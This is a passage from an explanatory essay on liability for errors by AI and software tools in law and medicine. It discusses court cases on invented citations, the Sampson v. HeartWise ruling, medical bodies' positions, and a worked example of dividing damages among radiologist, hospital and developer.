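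The English High Court took a similar position in its Ayinde judgment of June 2025, which covered two cases. In one, a junior barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim for housing. In the other, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of 45 cited cases didn't exist. The client had found them using AI, and his solicitor had relied on his research without checking it.

The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, as they would a trainee's work. It considered the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but referred her to her regulator instead. The court warned that in future cases it would ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers had met their responsibility to prevent such errors.

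In *Johnson v. Dunn*, in July 2025, a US federal judge in Alabama decided who at a law firm was responsible for invented citations in two motions. One lawyer had added the citations from ChatGPT, and two colleagues whose names were on the motions hadn't checked them. The judge publicly reprimanded all three and removed them from the case. She did not sanction the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and had acted reasonably.

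The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It listed more than 700 decisions worldwide by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. More people now use AI and more opponents look for its mistakes, so the growth doesn't prove that the signature rule has failed. Many of the filings also came from people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose. But the database omits invented citations that nobody noticed.

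In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders drafted with AI after lawyers pointed out errors. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order that named people who weren't parties to the case. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy, and the opinion contained invented quotations. Both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks, and both tightened their procedures. Nobody fined either judge, though a lawyer who filed the same text could have expected a sanction.

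### Why the signature rule suits citations

The signature rule works fairly well here because a lawyer can check whether a case exists in minutes, using a legal database that doesn't depend on the AI. Checking 20 citations at five minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes. The lawyer usually chooses the tool and decides when the brief is ready. Her opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes, so she is more likely to be caught than an insurer's clinician who misses a letter.

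The rule is less fair for errors that take longer to find, such as citing a real case that doesn't support the argument or leaving out an important one. A lawyer can still reasonably answer for these errors, because clients pay her to know the law. But if her firm gives her 20 minutes to review a 40-page brief, the firm should answer for them too.

### What the Alabama court decided about HeartWise

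In medicine, the person who signs off may be unable to check the software's work, or may never try. In August 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic used a HeartWise screening programme of up to 31 tests, according to the Alabama Supreme Court's 2023 opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, reproduced by Justia.

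Clinic staff took the measurements and sent them to HeartWise in Texas, where employees entered them into software that labelled each result normal or abnormal. The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound data in the normal range. A nurse practitioner reviewed the report with him and, according to his mother, told him in effect that he was healthy. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart muscle disease. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

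HeartWise's licence stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care", so it was formally up to the doctors to decide whether Sampson's heart needed more tests. But the "normal" label may have settled the question, because nobody had looked at the images. The judges didn't describe the software as AI, but a hospital could buy an AI tool on the same terms.

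Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The lower court ruled for all of them without a trial. On appeal, the Supreme Court upheld the ruling for HeartWise on negligence, for several reasons:

- The licence left interpretation and diagnosis to the doctors. HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for having accurate protocols in its software.
- The widow hadn't alleged that HeartWise failed at either task, and she had no evidence that it did.
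- Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic, not HeartWise, for using a programme built for people in their fifties to screen a 29-year-old.
- Her allegations concerned medical care, which comes under a state malpractice law that, as she conceded, didn't apply to HeartWise.

Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes HeartWise's success to the licence, but omits the other reasons for that success and the fraud claim, which the court revived. HeartWise had told the judges that its software was a tool like an X-ray, which doctors order and interpret. But it promised in its brochure that the assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", and the widow alleged that its website had misled her husband about what the tests could find.

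The court let the claim continue because there was enough evidence that Sampson had relied on the website. It didn't decide whether the advertising was false or had caused his death, because HeartWise hadn't raised those points in the lower court. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors, but only because those defendants had never asked the lower court to dismiss the claims. The opinion therefore doesn't establish whether the doctors were careless.

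The case binds only Alabama's courts, but it is a warning to software companies that expect a licence to protect them completely. A licence can leave diagnosis to a doctor, but what the company told patients can still count against it. A patient who could prove that a tool's protocols were inaccurate would have a better negligence claim than Sampson's widow had.

### What the medical organisations want

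The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US bodies that license and discipline doctors, said in its 2024 guidance that a doctor who chooses to use AI remains responsible for the patient's care and for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations. It advised doctors to be ready to explain why they followed a recommendation, and to document their reasons if they didn't.

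Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA objected that this made physicians solely liable and argued for shared liability, according to Law360. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was also surprised by the emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and that developers might too.

Part of this disagreement is about what "responsible" means. Medical boards can discipline a doctor for careless work, but they don't decide who compensates the patient. A board could hold a doctor fully responsible for failing to open a scan, while a court made the hospital and the developer pay most of the damages.

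The AMA has sought limits on physicians' liability for AI since 2023. In June 2026, it adopted policies under which AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. It also opposed insurers replacing physician review with autonomous or semiautonomous AI in coverage decisions.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that an American Medical Association (AMA) issue brief gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argued that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when they have little control over how the AI is developed and used. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also targeted vendors' indemnification clauses, which might require a hospital to reimburse a vendor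 for damages the vendor owes to a patient.

In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI tool they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harmful errors by tools they require physicians to use. The AMA is also concerned about plausible recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses, which a physician may have no way to verify. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

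Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, and argue that opaque systems make flaws hard to identify. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's risk. This regulatory position does not address who should pay an injured patient. Developers may argue, as HeartWise did in court, that they supply a tool and the doctor practises medicine.

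Each group would assign most of the burden to someone else. They could all be partly right, because the doctor reads the scan, the hospital sets her workload and the developer knows how it trained the software.

### Can doctors have the final say and a liability shield?

The AMA's requests look inconsistent, though whether they are depends on what the liability protection covers. If doctors must have the final say because their judgment protects patients, it is odd for them to avoid liability when that judgment fails.

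A hospital that requires a tool should answer for choosing it. But a radiologist who must use the tool may still be free to disagree with it. If she has the scan and enough time to read it, she has the final say in practice as well as on paper, and she should answer for missing an obvious fracture. Her position is different if the hospital punishes her for overriding the tool or schedules more scans than she can read.

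The case for shielding the doctor from blame is stronger when she can't verify the inputs. Suppose a system recommends a blood thinner based on an old kidney test and doesn't show her which result it used. She can't be blamed for missing an error she had no way to discover, but her approval didn't protect the patient from it either. If a hospital's doctors often needed this defence, they wouldn't really be deciding, and the hospital should stop counting their signatures as review.

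A rule that protected every doctor who used a tool "as intended" from liability would be too broad. A doctor could follow the manufacturer's instructions and still approve a report that contradicts the scan on her screen. The rule would also give her a reason to agree with the AI if it protected her for agreeing but not for relying on her own judgment.

The AMA can therefore ask for both without contradiction if the shield covers only errors that a careful doctor couldn't have found with the records, time and authority she had. Someone else must also be liable for those errors, or the patient will bear the loss. Doctors must also be able to refuse to approve a recommendation they can't check, without being penalised for the delay.

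According to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker at an AMA event argued that physicians are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and that developers should therefore have to tell them what AI tools can and can't do. This position is consistent, but it works only if doctors can use the information during an appointment. A doctor who is warned that a tool is less accurate for some patients still won't know whether it is wrong about the patient she is seeing.

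### Three liability rules and one misread scan

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a severe headache. The hospital requires radiologists to use software that marks bleeding in the brain. The software misses a small bleed, and the radiologist reports the scan as normal. The patient goes home, bleeds again and suffers brain damage. A court values the loss at $900,000.

All three parties could have prevented the error. The developer knew that its software missed more bleeds on an older type of scanner, which this hospital uses, but didn't tell the hospital. The hospital scheduled three minutes per scan, although its radiologists had asked for eight. The radiologist skipped a set of images that would have made the bleed easier to see.

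If only the radiologist who signs the report is liable for an error, the patient knows whom to sue and the radiologist has a reason to look carefully. But only the developer can retrain the software and only the hospital can lengthen her appointments, and neither is liable. She may respond by ordering extra scans or reporting doubtful findings, which costs money and worries patients.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest AI could increase this pressure. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73 percent sided with the patient if an AI had found the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to accept the AI's positive findings even when she thinks they are wrong. But the participants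 read short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear from experts and discuss the case.

**If the developer pays for the injuries**, it has a reason to test its software on older scanners, warn hospitals and fix the flaw. Suppose the flaw causes four such injuries a year across all the developer's customers, at a total cost of $3.6 million, and better testing would prevent them for $1 million a year. The developer would save $2.6 million a year by testing. If radiologists paid instead, it would have no direct financial reason to test.

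But the developer can't make the hospital give radiologists more time. If the developer pays for every missed bleed, the hospital can keep the three-minute schedule at no extra cost. The developer may also make the software flag anything remotely suspicious, or stop selling it to hospitals with older scanners, even if it would help their patients. A small company may go bankrupt after a few large claims, so this rule needs compulsory insurance.

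The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly takes this approach. It treats software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless. The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but courts can presume either point if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help someone refused a loan because of faulty software.

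The parties share the loss according to what each controlled. A court might order the developer to pay half because it concealed a known weakness, the hospital 35 percent because of its schedule, and the radiologist 15 percent because she skipped the images. Each party then has some reason to correct what it controls.

| Rule | Radiologist pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
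| Signer pays | $900,000 | $0 | $0 | More cautious reading, but the flaw and the schedule remain |
| Developer pays | $0 | $0 | $900,000 | Better software, but the schedule remains |
| Shared by control | $135,000 | $315,000 | $450,000 | Each party has a reason to prevent its own mistakes |

In practice, the radiologist's employer or insurer would probably pay her share, which weakens her financial incentive under any of the rules. A claim can still damage her reputation and lead to a complaint to her medical board.

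Sharing the loss can also weaken incentives. If the developer expected to pay only 25 percent, the four annual injuries would cost it $900,000, and it would save money by skipping the $1 million of testing. Courts can reduce this problem by holding liable only the parties that failed to take reasonable care. If the hospital and radiologist had taken reasonable care, the developer would owe the full $900,000 for each injury and would have reason to pay for the testing.

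The greater difficulty is finding out who controlled what. Cohen warns in Medical Brief that the parties may blame one another, and that contracts between them may already have shifted the liability. Patients may also struggle to get information about how an AI works or to prove that it caused the harm. An injured patient shouldn't have to resolve this before receiving any money. The law could let her recover the full amount from any party at fault, which could then claim the others' shares from them.

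Dividing responsibility according to each party's control is the best of the three rules when several parties could have prevented the harm. It also explains why the signature rule works for invented citations in court briefs. The lawyer chose the tool, could have checked the citations and decided to file the brief, so her share of the responsibility is usually close to 100 percent. Once Utah's prescription pilots stop requiring a physician's approval, however, there may be no signer to blame, and the company running the AI should answer for a bad renewal.

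### Wrongful refusals and contracts

Responsibility should be easier to assign when an insurer wrongly refuses a spinal fusion. The insurer chose the software, decided what its clinician would see and set her workload. If the software missed the physiotherapy letter and she had no reason to look for it, the insurer should compensate the patient, and may then claim part of the compensation from the software supplier.

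US law often prevents this. Under the federal law on employee benefits, a patient with health insurance from a private employer can generally recover only the benefit the plan refused and sometimes her legal fees. She usually can't claim compensation for the pain, lost wages or permanent damage that the refusal caused. The insurer therefore has final authority over the payment without being liable for most of the harm a wrong refusal causes, which is another reason for a regulator to check its refusals directly.

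An organisation can't change these laws, but it can avoid making the problem worse in its contracts. A hospital buying the scan-reading software should refuse to indemnify the developer for defects in the product. It should require the developer to disclose known weaknesses, report new ones promptly and carry enough insurance to pay a serious claim. If a small hospital lacks the bargaining power to get all of this, it should at least find out which losses its own insurance covers.

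The hospital should also keep the evidence needed to divide responsibility fairly, because without it a court may have little evidence of who was responsible beyond the name on the report. For each scan, the hospital should record the software version, its output, which images the radiologist opened, how much time she had, and any objection she raised. She should be able to see and correct her own record. Radiologists may reasonably worry that managers will use the record to monitor their speed, so the hospital should let others use it only for safety reviews and legal claims.
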